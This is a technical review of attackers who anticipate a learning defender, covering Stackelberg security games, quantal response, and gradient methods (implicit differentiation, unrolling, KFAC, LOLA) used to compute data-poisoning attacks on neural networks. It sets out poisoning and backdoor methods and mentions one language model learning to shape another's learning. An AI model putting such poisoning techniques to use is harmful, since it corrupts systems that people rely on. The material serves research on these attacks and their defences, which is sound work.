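# Attackers who anticipate a learning defender: bilevel optimisation compared with naive attacker models

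## The learner, the attacker and the order of play

When a defender learns from past attacks, each attack succeeds or fails and also becomes data that the defender uses to decide what to do next. Researchers in game theory, computer security and machine learning study how much attackers can gain by choosing attacks to influence what the defender learns, and how defenders who expect this can respond.

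Wildlife protection is a common example. Rangers record where they find snares, fit a statistical model to these records to predict where poachers will strike, and plan the next patrols from the predictions. The PAWS software, which *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes, does this with data from real parks. *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen, Sinha and He, 2021) considers a park with several poachers, where the rangers cannot tell whose snare is whose and so fit one model to all of them. Most of the poachers behave as they would if nobody were keeping records, but one knows about the model. This poacher sets some snares in places that a poacher out for the best catch would avoid, so that the model is wrong and later patrols leave the good places unguarded.

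The rangers are a learning defender, or learner, because they fit a model to data that an attacker can influence and then act on the model. The poacher who knows this is an anticipating attacker. Each side's best strategy depends heavily on who moves first.

### Leaders, followers and bilevel problems

A Stackelberg game has two players who move in sequence. The leader commits to a choice, and the follower sees it and replies. The leader can work out the reply in advance and choose with that reply in mind. Written in symbols, with $x$ for the leader's choice and $y$ for the follower's, the leader's problem is

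$$\min_{x \in X} F(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y \in S(x) = \arg\min_{y' \in Y} f(x, y').$$

Here $F$ is the leader's loss, $f$ is the follower's loss, and $S(x)$ is the set of the follower's best replies to $x$. (A player who wants to maximise something minimises its negative.) This is a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation problem with the solution of another as a constraint. The leader's choice affects $F$ both directly and through the change it causes in $y$. The rate of that change is the response derivative, and most of the technical work goes into computing it.

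If the two losses are exact opposites, the game is zero-sum and the bilevel problem becomes a minimax problem. Often they are not exact opposites. For example, a poacher who wants animals and a ranger who wants to protect them may value the same corner of the park differently.

When the follower has several equally good replies, the leader's loss may depend on which one the follower picks, and the formula does not specify this. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) explains that the optimistic reading assumes the follower picks the reply that is best for the leader, while the pessimistic reading assumes it picks the worst. The optimistic reading is easier to compute. Under the pessimistic reading, the leader must also search for the worst of the tied replies, which in effect adds a third level, according to *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*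 (2025).

### The security game and quantal response

Much of the work on deceptive attackers uses one particular Stackelberg game, the security game. A defender has $K$ guards, patrols or other resources and more than $K$ targets to protect. The defender commits to a coverage probability $c_i$ for each target $i$, the chance that somebody is protecting it, and these probabilities add up to at most $K$. The attacker watches for long enough to know the probabilities, though not where the guards will be on a given day, and then picks a target. An attack on an unprotected target gives the attacker a reward $R^a_i$ and the defender a penalty $P^d_i$. If the target is protected, the attacker gets a penalty $P^a_i$, lower than the reward, and the defender a reward $R^d_i$, higher than the penalty. The expected payoffs from an attack on target $i$ are therefore

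$$U^a_i(c_i) = c_i P^a_i + (1 - c_i) R^a_i, \qquad U^d_i(c_i) = c_i R^d_i + (1 - c_i) P^d_i.$$

Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, give a small example in which one guard protects two targets, A and B. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at A and 1 at B, and a failed attack is worth nothing. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target. The defender's best commitment is to guard A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, which makes each target worth 3/4 to the attacker on average. The attacker is then indifferent between the targets, but the defender loses 1/4 on average if the attacker chooses A and 3/4 if the attacker chooses B. The usual solution concept, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour and so chooses A. Gan and colleagues justify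 this assumption by pointing out that the defender could guard A very slightly less, which would make the attacker strictly prefer A.

That attacker never makes a mistake. Real ones do, and for this reason defenders often fit a model called quantal response, in which the attacker chooses better targets more often but not always. The probability of an attack on target $i$ is

$$q_i(c; \lambda) = \frac{e^{\lambda U^a_i(c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U^a_j(c_j)}}.$$

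The parameter $\lambda$ measures the attacker's rationality. At $\lambda = 0$ the attacker picks targets uniformly at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the choice approaches the best response. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) use the model for cyber deception, where the defender sets up decoys hoping that attackers will make mistakes. Later models of poachers keep the exponential form but replace the expected payoff with a function of the coverage and features of the area, which has several parameters to learn instead of one.

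The defender uses the formula to estimate $\lambda$ from recorded attacks. Suppose that the guard in the example splits the time equally between the targets, so that A is worth 1.5 to the attacker and B is worth 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, about 73% of attacks go to A. A defender who has recorded 73 attacks on A and 27 on B will estimate $\lambda$ at about 1, the value that makes those records most likely. If one attacker then adds 20 attacks on B, A's share falls to 73 attacks out of 120, and the estimate drops to about 0.44. The defender will then plan against attackers who seem much more erratic than they are.

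### Three orders of play

In the poaching case the attacker leads by setting snares, and the rangers fit their model in response. Machine learning researchers call this kind of attack poisoning, which means adding or changing training data to alter the model learned from it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write it as a bilevel problem in which the leader chooses a set of poisoned examples and the follower chooses the model's parameters. The follower minimises the training loss on clean and poisoned examples together, while the leader tries to maximise the loss on a separate validation set. A cap on the number of poisoned examples, as a fraction of the clean ones, limits the leader's power. The follower need not know that there is a game, because training the model in the ordinary way is already the best reply.

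*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) separates untargeted attacks, which degrade the model in general, from targeted ones, which change what it does with particular inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a weakness during training and exploits it later with a trigger in the input. Some attackers have the training data and procedure. Others do not know the learner's details and have to plan the attack on a surrogate, a stand-in for that learner.

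The deceptive poacher's problem has one more level than a poisoner's. The number of snares at each target determines the estimate of $\lambda$, the estimate determines the patrols, and the patrols determine what the poacher can earn. Nguyen and colleagues therefore have three nested optimisation problems. They also cap the deceptive poacher's attacks at a fixed proportion of everyone else's, and do not allow this poacher to remove or move the others' snares.

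The defender can also move first, committing to a model to which the attacker then adapts. *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments* (Handina and Mazumdar, 2024) compares the two orders of play. The losses are the same in both, but the orders differ in whose best response is nested inside the other's problem. A learner who leads looks for the model with the lowest loss after the attacker has responded, which may not be the model that best fits the data collected so far. In the Stackelberg prediction game, a learner publishes a linear predictor, and a data provider then alters the inputs to it. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) gives the provider the competing goals of pushing each prediction towards a preferred value and keeping each altered input close to the original. If the two sides move at the same time,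 the corresponding model is a Nash prediction game.

A defender who moves first may be uncertain about something other than the attacker. In an example from *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026), a ranger predicts where the elephants are and commits to patrols based on that prediction. The poachers know where the elephants are and respond to the patrols. The harm a prediction error does to the ranger then depends on what it lets the poachers do.

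Who leads in practice depends partly on how quickly each side adapts, as Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* with the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers write emails to get past it, and the filter's owner is the leader. If the owner instead retrains it every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, an email that beats the current filter is of little use to them. They should write emails that will get past the filter the owner will have trained on those same emails, which makes the spammers the leaders. A defender who reacts quickly to new data therefore becomes the follower, perhaps without noticing.

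Nguyen and Sinha (2023), in *Behavioral Learning in Security Games*, study repeated play that combines the two orders. In each round, the defender fits a model to all past patrols and attacks, uses it to plan a new patrol, and then faces a new batch of attacks, which is added to the records. The attacker sees the patrol strategy before attacking, so the defender leads within each round, but the attacks also shape every later model, which puts the attacker first across rounds. The attacker maximises the total payoff over all rounds, and so may accept a poor result now for better ones later.

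*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) adds another commitment to such a loop. The defender chooses a whole learning procedure before the first round, and the attacker knows what it is. A defender whom the attacker could exploit as a follower can become a leader again by committing in advance to how the data will be used. Gan and colleagues use the same idea when they let the defender announce a policy, a rule that sets the coverage for each thing the defender might learn.

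### Four assumptions that go by the name "naive"

Researchers call both defenders and attacker models naive, and the word can refer to at least four assumptions. The defender makes two of them, and the attacker, or the researcher who designs the attack, makes the other two.

A defender who assumes the data are honest treats recorded attacks as true samples of how attackers behave. Fitting a quantal response model still relies on this assumption, because the model allows for accidental mistakes but not deliberate ones. In *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, Butler, Nguyen and Sinha (2021) call this defender naive, in contrast to a wary defender, who allows for manipulation when choosing a strategy. They arrange the players by levels of reasoning. At level 1, the attacker plays truthfully and the defender learns and plans in the ordinary way. A level 2 attacker deceives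 a defender it assumes is at level 1, and a level 2 defender tries to counter that deception.

So the deceiver too relies on an assumption, that the defender is naive. One could instead look for an equilibrium, in which each side reasons correctly about the other without limit. Butler and colleagues decide against this, partly because their defender knows nothing in advance about the honest attackers and would need an answer for every way they might behave, and partly because people in experimental games mostly reason only a level or two deep.

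The defender also assumes that the attacker is short-sighted, or myopic, meaning that it picks the action with the highest payoff in the current round. Many theorists who design learning procedures for defenders make the same assumption. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) cites a line of work on learning the best commitment from a follower's replies, all of which assumes a myopic follower. A myopic attacker replies honestly, but an attacker that plans ahead may also reply almost honestly if lying would not benefit it.

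Haghtalab and colleagues make this precise with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The attacker multiplies a payoff by $\gamma$ for each round it is delayed, so at $\gamma = 0.9$, a payoff ten rounds away counts for about 35% of its value. Such an attacker will give up very little today to mislead a defender who is slow to act on new data. This trade-off hardly arises in a standard poisoning attack on an image classifier, because a poisoned image by itself gives the attacker no immediate payoff to sacrifice.

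*The model is fixed while the attack is optimised.* Here the attacker is the naive party, because it searches for better poisoned examples as if the learner were not going to train on them. Lu and colleagues explain why this fails if done literally. The poisoned examples do not appear in the validation loss and affect it only through the parameters the learner gets from training on them. If those parameters are held constant, the gradient with respect to the poisoned examples is zero, so the search cannot improve them.

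Attackers who want to keep the model fixed therefore need a different objective. One method, which Lu and colleagues attribute to Geiping and co-workers, keeps the model at the parameters it would have after clean training and looks for poisoned examples that would push those parameters in a harmful direction. This choice seems deliberate, since it avoids retraining the model repeatedly. A defender can likewise treat the attackers as fixed, by optimising a model as if they would not change their behaviour.

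Most learners have hyperparameters, settings that somebody chooses separately from the parameters learned in training. One example is the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from following its training data too closely. An attacker may account fully for how the parameters will respond to poisoned data and still assume that the defender will leave the hyperparameters unchanged. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) find this assumption in earlier attacks on support vector machines, a type of classifier, and on methods that select which features a model uses.

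A defender with a small set of trusted examples can choose the settings again after the poisoned data arrive, even without knowing that an attack took place. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues include this response in the attacker's problem by giving its upper level two objectives. The defender chooses settings that minimise the loss on the trusted examples, and the attacker chooses poisoned data that maximise the damage. The lower level trains the model given both choices.

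## How to take a gradient through a learner

A leader in a bilevel problem could try many choices, work out the follower's reply to each, and keep the best one. This is practical if the choice is a single number. But an attacker who alters one 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image has 784 numbers to choose, and each trial requires retraining a model. Attackers and defenders therefore use gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to all the numbers improves the objective fastest.

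### The term that a fixed-model gradient drops

Suppose that the follower has exactly one best reply $y^*(x)$ to each choice $x$. The leader's loss is then $F(x, y^*(x))$, a function of $x$ alone, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dF}{dx} = \nabla_x F + \left(\frac{dy^*}{dx}\right)^{\top} \nabla_y F.$$

The first term is the direct effect of $x$ with the reply held constant. The second is the effect through the reply, which combines the response derivative $dy^*/dx$ with the leader's sensitivity to the reply. The whole expression is the total gradient, which many papers call the hypergradient or metagradient. The fixed-model gradient is the first term alone.

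Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write this equation for an attacker who changes a training example to raise the learner's loss on clean validation data. As Lu and colleagues noted, the fixed-model gradient is then zero, so the attacker can use only the second term. Some support vector machines are exceptions because they store training examples and compare new inputs with them, so a stored poisoned example enters the validation loss directly.

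If the defender leads, the fixed-model gradient is usually not zero, but it can point to the wrong place. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) tests its methods on a toy game that shows this. For each coordinate, the defender picks a number $d$ and the attacker replies with a number $a$. The attacker's utility is $-3(a-d)^2$, so the best reply is $a = d$. The defender's utility is $-7d - a^2$. If she accounts for the reply, her gradient is $-7 - 2d$, which is zero at $d = -3.5$, where her utility is 12.25. If she holds the attacker fixed, her gradient is $-7$ everywhere. Following it, she lowers $d$ forever, and once $d$ is below $-7$ she does worse than at $d = 0$. Observing the attacker's new reply after each step does not help her, because this gradient does not depend on $a$.

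A poisoning problem can be just as small. A learner has nine clean data points that sum to 0, and the attacker adds a tenth point, $z$. The learner chooses the number $w$ that minimises half the summed squared error,

$$f(z, w) = \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^{9} (w - x_i)^2 + \tfrac12 (w - z)^2.$$

The derivative of the learner's loss with respect to $w$ is $10w - z$, so the loss is smallest at $w = z/10$, the mean of the ten points. The attacker wants $w$ to be far from 0, the clean mean, so it maximises $w^2$. At $z = 5$, $w$ is 0.5 and the attacker's objective is 0.25. The objective changes with $w$ at the rate $2w = 1$, and the response derivative $dw/dz$ is 0.1, so the total gradient is $1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$. Moving $z$ to 5.1 raises the objective to 0.2601, which confirms a rate of about 0.1. The fixed-model gradient is zero because $w^2$ does not contain $z$.

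### Implicit differentiation

Most learners have no formula like $z/10$. Implicit differentiation gets the response derivative without one, from the equation that holds at the follower's optimum. There the slope of the follower's loss is zero, and it has to stay zero when $x$ changes and the follower adjusts:

$$\nabla_y f(x, y^*(x)) = 0.$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives

$$\nabla^2_{yx} f + \nabla^2_{yy} f \, \frac{dy^*}{dx} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dy^*}{dx} = -\left(\nabla^2_{yy} f\right)^{-1} \nabla^2_{yx} f.$$

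The matrix $\nabla^2_{yy} f$ is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. The other matrix contains the mixed derivatives, which measure how much the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$ changes as $x$ changes. In the example, the Hessian is 10 and the mixed derivative is $-1$, so the formula gives $dw/dz = 0.1$. The deceptive poacher's three-level problem requires two such derivatives, one through the patrol planning and one through the estimate of $\lambda$.

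Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, state the usual conditions for the formula, which are that the follower has a unique optimum for every $x$ and that the Hessian is invertible. If the loss is flat in some direction, the follower can move that way without changing its loss, so the equation does not determine its response.

A strongly convex loss, whose curvature stays above some positive number in every direction, meets both conditions. Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, assume more generally that the learner's update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two starting points closer together. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and the total gradient exists there. Gradient descent with a short enough step is a contraction if the strongly convex loss is also smooth, but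 the result also covers learners that settle at a fixed point without minimising any loss.

Solla and Royset (2026) point out in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* that when the follower's optimum is not unique, the leader's loss may have several values for the same $x$, and even the optimistic version can jump. For example, a follower who minimises $xy$ with $y$ between $-1$ and 1 picks $-1$ when $x$ is positive and 1 when $x$ is negative, and has no preference when $x = 0$. The reply jumps at $x = 0$, so it has no gradient there. Adding a small multiple of $y^2$ to the follower's loss makes the reply unique and continuous. Solla and Royset add such a term and another that smooths any kinks in the follower's problem. They prove that, under local conditions, the solutions approach stationary points of the original problem, where the total gradient is zero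 or nearly zero. Ordinary regularisation often includes the same kind of penalty on large parameters, which makes the optimum unique if the rest of the loss is convex.

Computing and inverting a Hessian for $p$ parameters takes time proportional to $p^3$ and memory proportional to $p^2$, according to Muñoz-González and colleagues. A network with a million parameters would need a matrix of a trillion entries. Attackers get around part of this by never forming the inverse. They need only the vector $v$ that solves

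$$\left(\nabla^2_{yy} f\right) v = \nabla_y F,$$

and then the total gradient is $\nabla_x F - (\nabla^2_{yx} f)^{\top} v$. The conjugate gradient method finds $v$ by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian, and each product costs about as much as two ordinary gradients, taken at slightly different parameters and subtracted.

The choice of equation to differentiate also affects the amount of computation. Newton's method trains a model with steps that already use the inverse Hessian. At the optimum, the slope of the loss and the Newton step are both zero, so you could differentiate either equation. *One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms* (2023) puts the number of operations on the order of $p^3$ for the slope and $p^4$ for the step.

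Implicit differentiation assumes that the learner has reached its optimum. Training always stops at some finite accuracy, and Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that the gradient may then be too imprecise to use. They considered the method impractical for neural networks, both for this reason and because it requires too much computation.

### Unrolling the training steps

Unrolling does not need an optimum. It treats training as a sequence of steps, $y_t = \Phi(y_{t-1}, x)$, and differentiates each of them:

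$$\frac{dy_t}{dx} = A_t \frac{dy_{t-1}}{dx} + B_t, \qquad A_t = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial y}, \quad B_t = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}.$$

Here $B_t$ is the new influence of $x$ at step $t$, and $A_t$ passes on the influence from earlier steps. Suppose that the learner in the example starts at $w = 0$ and uses gradient descent with step size 0.02. Each step is

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - 0.02\,(10 w_{t-1} - z) = 0.8\, w_{t-1} + 0.02\, z,$$

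so $A_t = 0.8$ and $B_t = 0.02$. The response derivative is 0.02 after one step, 0.036 after two and about 0.067 after five. In general it is $0.1(1 - 0.8^t)$, which approaches the 0.1 from implicit differentiation.

With $z = 5$, five steps take the learner to $w = 0.336$, and the total gradient is $2 \times 0.336 \times 0.067$, or about 0.045. That is less than half of 0.1, but it is correct for a learner who stops after five steps. The implicit formula would be wrong for that learner because it still gives a response derivative of 0.1. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) makes the training algorithm part of the problem's definition so that the leader can allow for its imperfections. An attacker who unrolls five steps against a learner who trains to convergence will underestimate what the poison can do.

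*Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) derives two ways to organise the calculation. Forward mode updates the matrix $dy_t/dx$ at each training step. Reverse mode trains first, recording every $y_t$, and then works backwards through the steps. It starts with the vector $a = \nabla_y F$ at the final parameters, and at each step it adds $B_t^{\top} a$ to a running total and then replaces $a$ with $A_t^{\top} a$. In the example, $a$ starts at 0.672 and the five backward steps add 0.0134, 0.0108, 0.0086, 0.0069 and 0.0055, which again sum to 0.045.

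The two modes always give the same result, but they need very different amounts of computing resources. The table uses the orders of growth given by Shaban and colleagues and by Mehra and Hamm, where $n$ is the number of variables the leader controls, $p$ is the number of model parameters and $T$ is the number of training steps. The last column applies them to one image of 784 pixels and a network with a million parameters that trains for 10,000 steps.

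| Method | Time, relative to training | Numbers to store | Storage in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward unrolling | about $n$ times | $np$ | 784 million |
| Reverse unrolling | a small multiple | $n + pT$ | 10 billion |
| Reverse unrolling with checkpoints | about twice that of plain reverse | $p\sqrt{T}$ | 100 million |
| Implicit differentiation with an iterative solver | a small multiple | $n + p$ | 1 million |

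Checkpointing saves the parameters only every $\sqrt{T}$ steps and recomputes the ones in between when the backward pass reaches them. The REPLAY algorithm, used in later poisoning experiments, also recomputes training states to save memory.

Forward mode suits a leader with few variables. It also produces a gradient after every training step, so the leader can adjust before training ends. Franceschi and colleagues suggest it for endless data streams, where reverse mode would hardly work. Naveiro and Ríos Insua use both modes for a defender who leads, unrolling the attacker's optimisation instead of a learner's. On their toy game, with 40 attacker steps, forward mode's running time grew in proportion to the number of dimensions, while reverse mode's stayed roughly constant.

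Back-gradient optimisation avoids storing the training path by running training backwards. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) does this for gradient descent with momentum, where the learner moves along a velocity, a running average of past gradients. Subtracting the last move from the current parameters gives the previous parameters. The gradient at those parameters is used to calculate the previous velocity, and the procedure repeats. This retraces the path exactly, apart from rounding errors, and takes about as long as the original training.

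Muñoz-González and colleagues applied the method to poisoning. Their attacker copies a training example and gives it a wrong label, which stays fixed. The attacker then trains the model for a limited number of steps, runs the training backwards to get the total gradient, moves the example slightly along it, and returns any out-of-range feature to its permitted range. This repeats until the validation loss stops rising. The number of training steps ranged from 60 for a classifier of handwritten digits to 200 for a small neural network. The method works for any learner whose updates are smooth, and they describe it as the first poisoning attack that could target neural networks without a surrogate.

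Their algorithm uses plain gradient descent. Its backward step uses the gradient at the later parameters because the earlier ones are not yet known, so it retraces the path only approximately. In the example, it would go from $w = 0.336$ back to 0.303, while the learner had actually been at 0.295. This error doesn't affect the final gradient here, because $A_t$ and $B_t$ are the same everywhere. In a neural network they vary with the parameters, so the error would carry over into the final gradient.

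### Cheaper substitutes and their errors

In *truncated unrolling*, the leader lets the learner train fully and then differentiates through only the last $k$ steps. In the example this gives a response derivative of $0.1(1 - 0.8^k)$, which is 0.067 for $k = 5$ and 0.099 for $k = 20$. Shaban and colleagues prove that for a strongly convex loss the error shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows, but the rate depends on the curvature. If the curvature in the example were 0.1 instead of 10, with the same step size, each step would multiply the error by 0.998 instead of 0.8, and five steps would capture only 1% of the response derivative.

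A gradient that is too small may still point the right way. Shaban and colleagues show that, under further conditions, differentiating through a single step is enough to reach a stationary point if the leader's loss does not depend directly on the leader's choice, as is usually the case in poisoning. But one of the other conditions can hold only if the leader has at least as many variables as the learner has parameters, and an attacker who poisons a few images to attack a large network has far fewer. They conjecture that this condition can be relaxed when $k$ is larger than 1.

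Truncation is riskier for a leader whose choice also has a direct effect, because it shrinks the indirect term of the total gradient but leaves the direct term unchanged. Shaban and colleagues construct a case in which the search never reaches a stationary point. The same happens in the toy game of Naveiro and Ríos Insua. With their step size of 0.1, differentiating through only the last step of the attacker's optimisation gives a response derivative of 0.6 instead of 1. The defender then stops where $-7 - 1.2d = 0$, at $d = -5.8$ instead of $-3.5$, and gets 6.8 instead of 12.25.

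*Approximate inverse Hessians.* Unrolling and implicit differentiation are closely related, because the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ is the sum of an infinite series,

$$H^{-1} = \eta \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (I - \eta H)^j,$$

for a small enough step size $\eta$. In the example this is $0.02\,(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots) = 0.1$. The first $k$ terms of this series, called a Neumann series, give the same answer as truncated unrolling at the optimum. The conjugate gradient method usually gets there faster. If the curvature is 100 times greater in the steepest direction than in the flattest, the error bounds that Shaban and colleagues compare have shrunk after 50 steps to about 61% of their starting value for the series and 0.5% for conjugate gradients. They still prefer truncated unrolling when the learner has not converged, since the implicit formula then comes with no control over the error.

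A leader must decide how long to train and how long to work on solving the linear system for $v$. *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (2020) treats these as two separate step counts that trade accuracy against speed. Many algorithms also save time with a warm start, beginning each new round of training from the previous solution. In a data poisoning experiment, Grazzi and colleagues found that warm starts could help, although their method remained competitive without them.

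The crudest approximation replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which assumes that the loss curves equally in all directions. In the example, this would make the response derivative 1 instead of 0.1, which a smaller step size could correct. With many parameters, no single step size can correct the error if the curvature differs between directions. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same push moves the learner a thousand times further in the second direction, but the approximation predicts equal movement in both.

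*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) uses an intermediate approximation, Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC). KFAC ignores interactions between a network's layers and builds each layer's curvature matrix from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. Inverting the two small matrices is enough to invert their combination. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, they have 2 million entries between them, while the full curvature matrix has a trillion. Within each layer, KFAC treats the inputs and the gradients as if they were unrelated.

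Liao and colleagues measured the errors on linear regression with 100 data points, where they could compute the exact inverse. With 500 parameters, the relative error was 0.8% for KFAC, 8% for ten steps of conjugate gradients, 14% for 50 terms of the Neumann series and 49% for the identity matrix. With 10 parameters, ten steps of conjugate gradients did better than KFAC. The test favours KFAC, whose approximation is exact for a linear model with squared error, apart from sampling noise.

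Their results on real networks are therefore more informative. In one task, the leader learns how much weight to give each training example when some labels are wrong. With ResNet-18, an image classifier, KFAC reached lower losses in less time than the solvers it replaced. The gap was smaller on simpler models. Recomputing the curvature only every tenth step reduced the time per step from 0.69 to 0.26 seconds but raised the best test loss from 1.24 to 1.35. KFAC also produced stronger poisoning attacks in less time than an earlier method that uses the Hessian.

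*Penalty and first-order methods.* Mehra and Hamm do without the inverse entirely. They replace the follower's problem with the condition that its slope is zero, and charge the leader for violating it:

$$\min_{x,\,y} \; F(x, y) + \frac{\rho}{2} \left\| \nabla_y f(x, y) \right\|^2.$$

The algorithm takes several steps on $y$, then one on $x$, and gradually increases the weight $\rho$. In the example, the attacker minimises $-w^2 + \frac{\rho}{2}(10w - z)^2$. At $z = 5$ and $\rho = 1$, the best $w$ is 0.510, slightly above the learner's choice of 0.5, and the resulting gradient for the attacker's objective is 0.102 instead of 0.1. With $\rho = 10$, the gradient is 0.1002. Mehra and Hamm prove that, when the leader has no other constraints, the penalty gives the implicit formula evaluated at slightly displaced parameters. The method fails if the weight is too low. Below $\rho = 0.02$, the attacker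 in the example gains more from moving $w$ than it loses to the penalty, and the problem has no solution.

The slope is also zero at saddle points and maxima, so with a neural network the method might settle on parameters that no training run would produce. When the learner has several optima, Mehra and Hamm's method converges to the optimistic solution, the optimum most favourable to the attacker, so an attacker who plans with it may expect more damage than the learner's training will cause.

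The penalty method still needs second derivatives because it differentiates a slope, whereas value-function methods need only first derivatives. They penalise the gap between the follower's loss at $y$ and the lowest loss the follower could reach. In the example, the attacker keeps two copies of the model. One trains normally and settles at $w = 0.5$. The other is also trained towards the attacker's goal and, with a penalty weight of 10, settles at 0.510. The attacker then compares how fast the training loss changes with $z$ in the two copies. The rates are 4.500 and 4.490, and 10 times their difference gives the gradient, about 0.102. Multiplying a small difference by a large weight also magnifies any error in training. If the normal copy stopped at 0.499 instead of 0.5, the gradient would be off by about 10%. Liao and colleagues are unsure how well these methods scale, because the reformulation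 often adds variables and constraints.

*Gradient matching.* The method that Lu and colleagues attribute to Geiping and co-workers, which keeps the model at its clean parameters, gets its objective from a one-step approximation. Suppose that the learner takes one step of size $\eta$ on the poisoned data. To a first approximation, the attacker's loss becomes

$$F\big(y - \eta \nabla_y f(x, y)\big) \approx F(y) - \eta \, \nabla_y F(y)^{\top} \nabla_y f(x, y).$$

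The attacker therefore looks for poisoned examples whose training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's loss, so that an ordinary training step on them also reduces that loss. The poisoned data $x$ appear in the last factor, so the gradient with respect to $x$ is not zero even though $y$ is fixed.

Matching gradients gives the attacker little information about where the learner will end up. In the example, the clean model is at $w = 0$, where the attacker's objective $w^2$ has zero slope, so there is nothing to match. Suppose instead that the attacker wants $w = 1$ and minimises $(w-1)^2$. At the clean model, every positive $z$ pushes $w$ in the right direction. If the attacker scores the match by the angle between the two gradients, $z = 1$ and $z = 100$ get the same score. After training, they lead to $w = 0.1$ and $w = 10$, and only $z = 10$ gives $w =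 1$.

### LOLA and the one-step learner

Learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, applies the same one-step expansion to two players who are both learning. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, contrast it with what they call a naive learner, who improves its own expected return $V$ by gradient steps and treats the other player as a static part of the environment. In other words, a naive learner follows a fixed-model gradient. A LOLA player assumes that the opponent is naive and about to take one learning step, and maximises the return it will get after that step. With $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the players' parameters and $\eta$ for the opponent's step size, player 1 follows

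$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V^1 + \eta \left( \nabla_{\theta_1} \nabla_{\theta_2} V^2 \right) \nabla_{\theta_2} V^1.$$

The first term is the naive gradient. In the second term, $\eta \nabla_{\theta_1} \nabla_{\theta_2} V^2$ is the response derivative after one step of unrolling, which corresponds to the 0.02 in the running example. Foerster and colleagues leave out another term, which arises because player 1's sensitivity to the opponent's parameters also depends on $\theta_1$.

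Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Pairs of naive learners ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA players learned something close to tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. A LOLA player also earned more than a naive opponent. The basic method needs access to the opponent's parameters, but they also tried a version that estimates those parameters from the opponent's behaviour.

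Later work changes what the player looks ahead to. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one language model learns to influence another, a naive learner, and updates only after the other has updated several times. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) differentiates through the opponent's beliefs instead of its policy parameters. This is closer to the rangers' situation, because their estimate of $\lambda$ is a belief about poachers.

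A LOLA player is right about a naive opponent and wrong about another LOLA player. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, built a small game to show what can happen when both make this mistake. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces $x$ and $y$. Their losses are

$$L^1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L^2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y.$$

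The squared term penalises forces that do not cancel, and the other terms reward each rider for pedalling forwards. Naive riders settle where $x + y = 1$, and if they contribute equally, both losses are 0. Two LOLA riders do not stay there, because each pushes harder, expecting the other to give way. If the step size is 0.1 and the update includes the term that Foerster and colleagues left out, they settle at $x + y = 4/3$ and each has a loss of about 0.44.

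The same behaviour helps the LOLA rider when its partner is naive. The naive rider does give way, so the LOLA rider keeps pedalling harder, and its loss falls by about 0.05 per step without limit. Whether anticipating the other side's learning helps therefore depends on whether the other side is doing the same.

Letcher and colleagues trace the failure to the second term of the LOLA gradient. Removing the part that tries to influence the opponent's step gives LookAhead, which predicts that step but treats it as fixed. LookAhead players converge to the stable resting points of a game if they start nearby and take small enough steps, but in the prisoner's dilemma they mostly defect. Stable Opponent Shaping, their compromise, keeps the influence term when it does not oppose LookAhead's direction, and shrinks it towards zero near a resting point. This method has the same convergence guarantee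 and still learns tit-for-tat.

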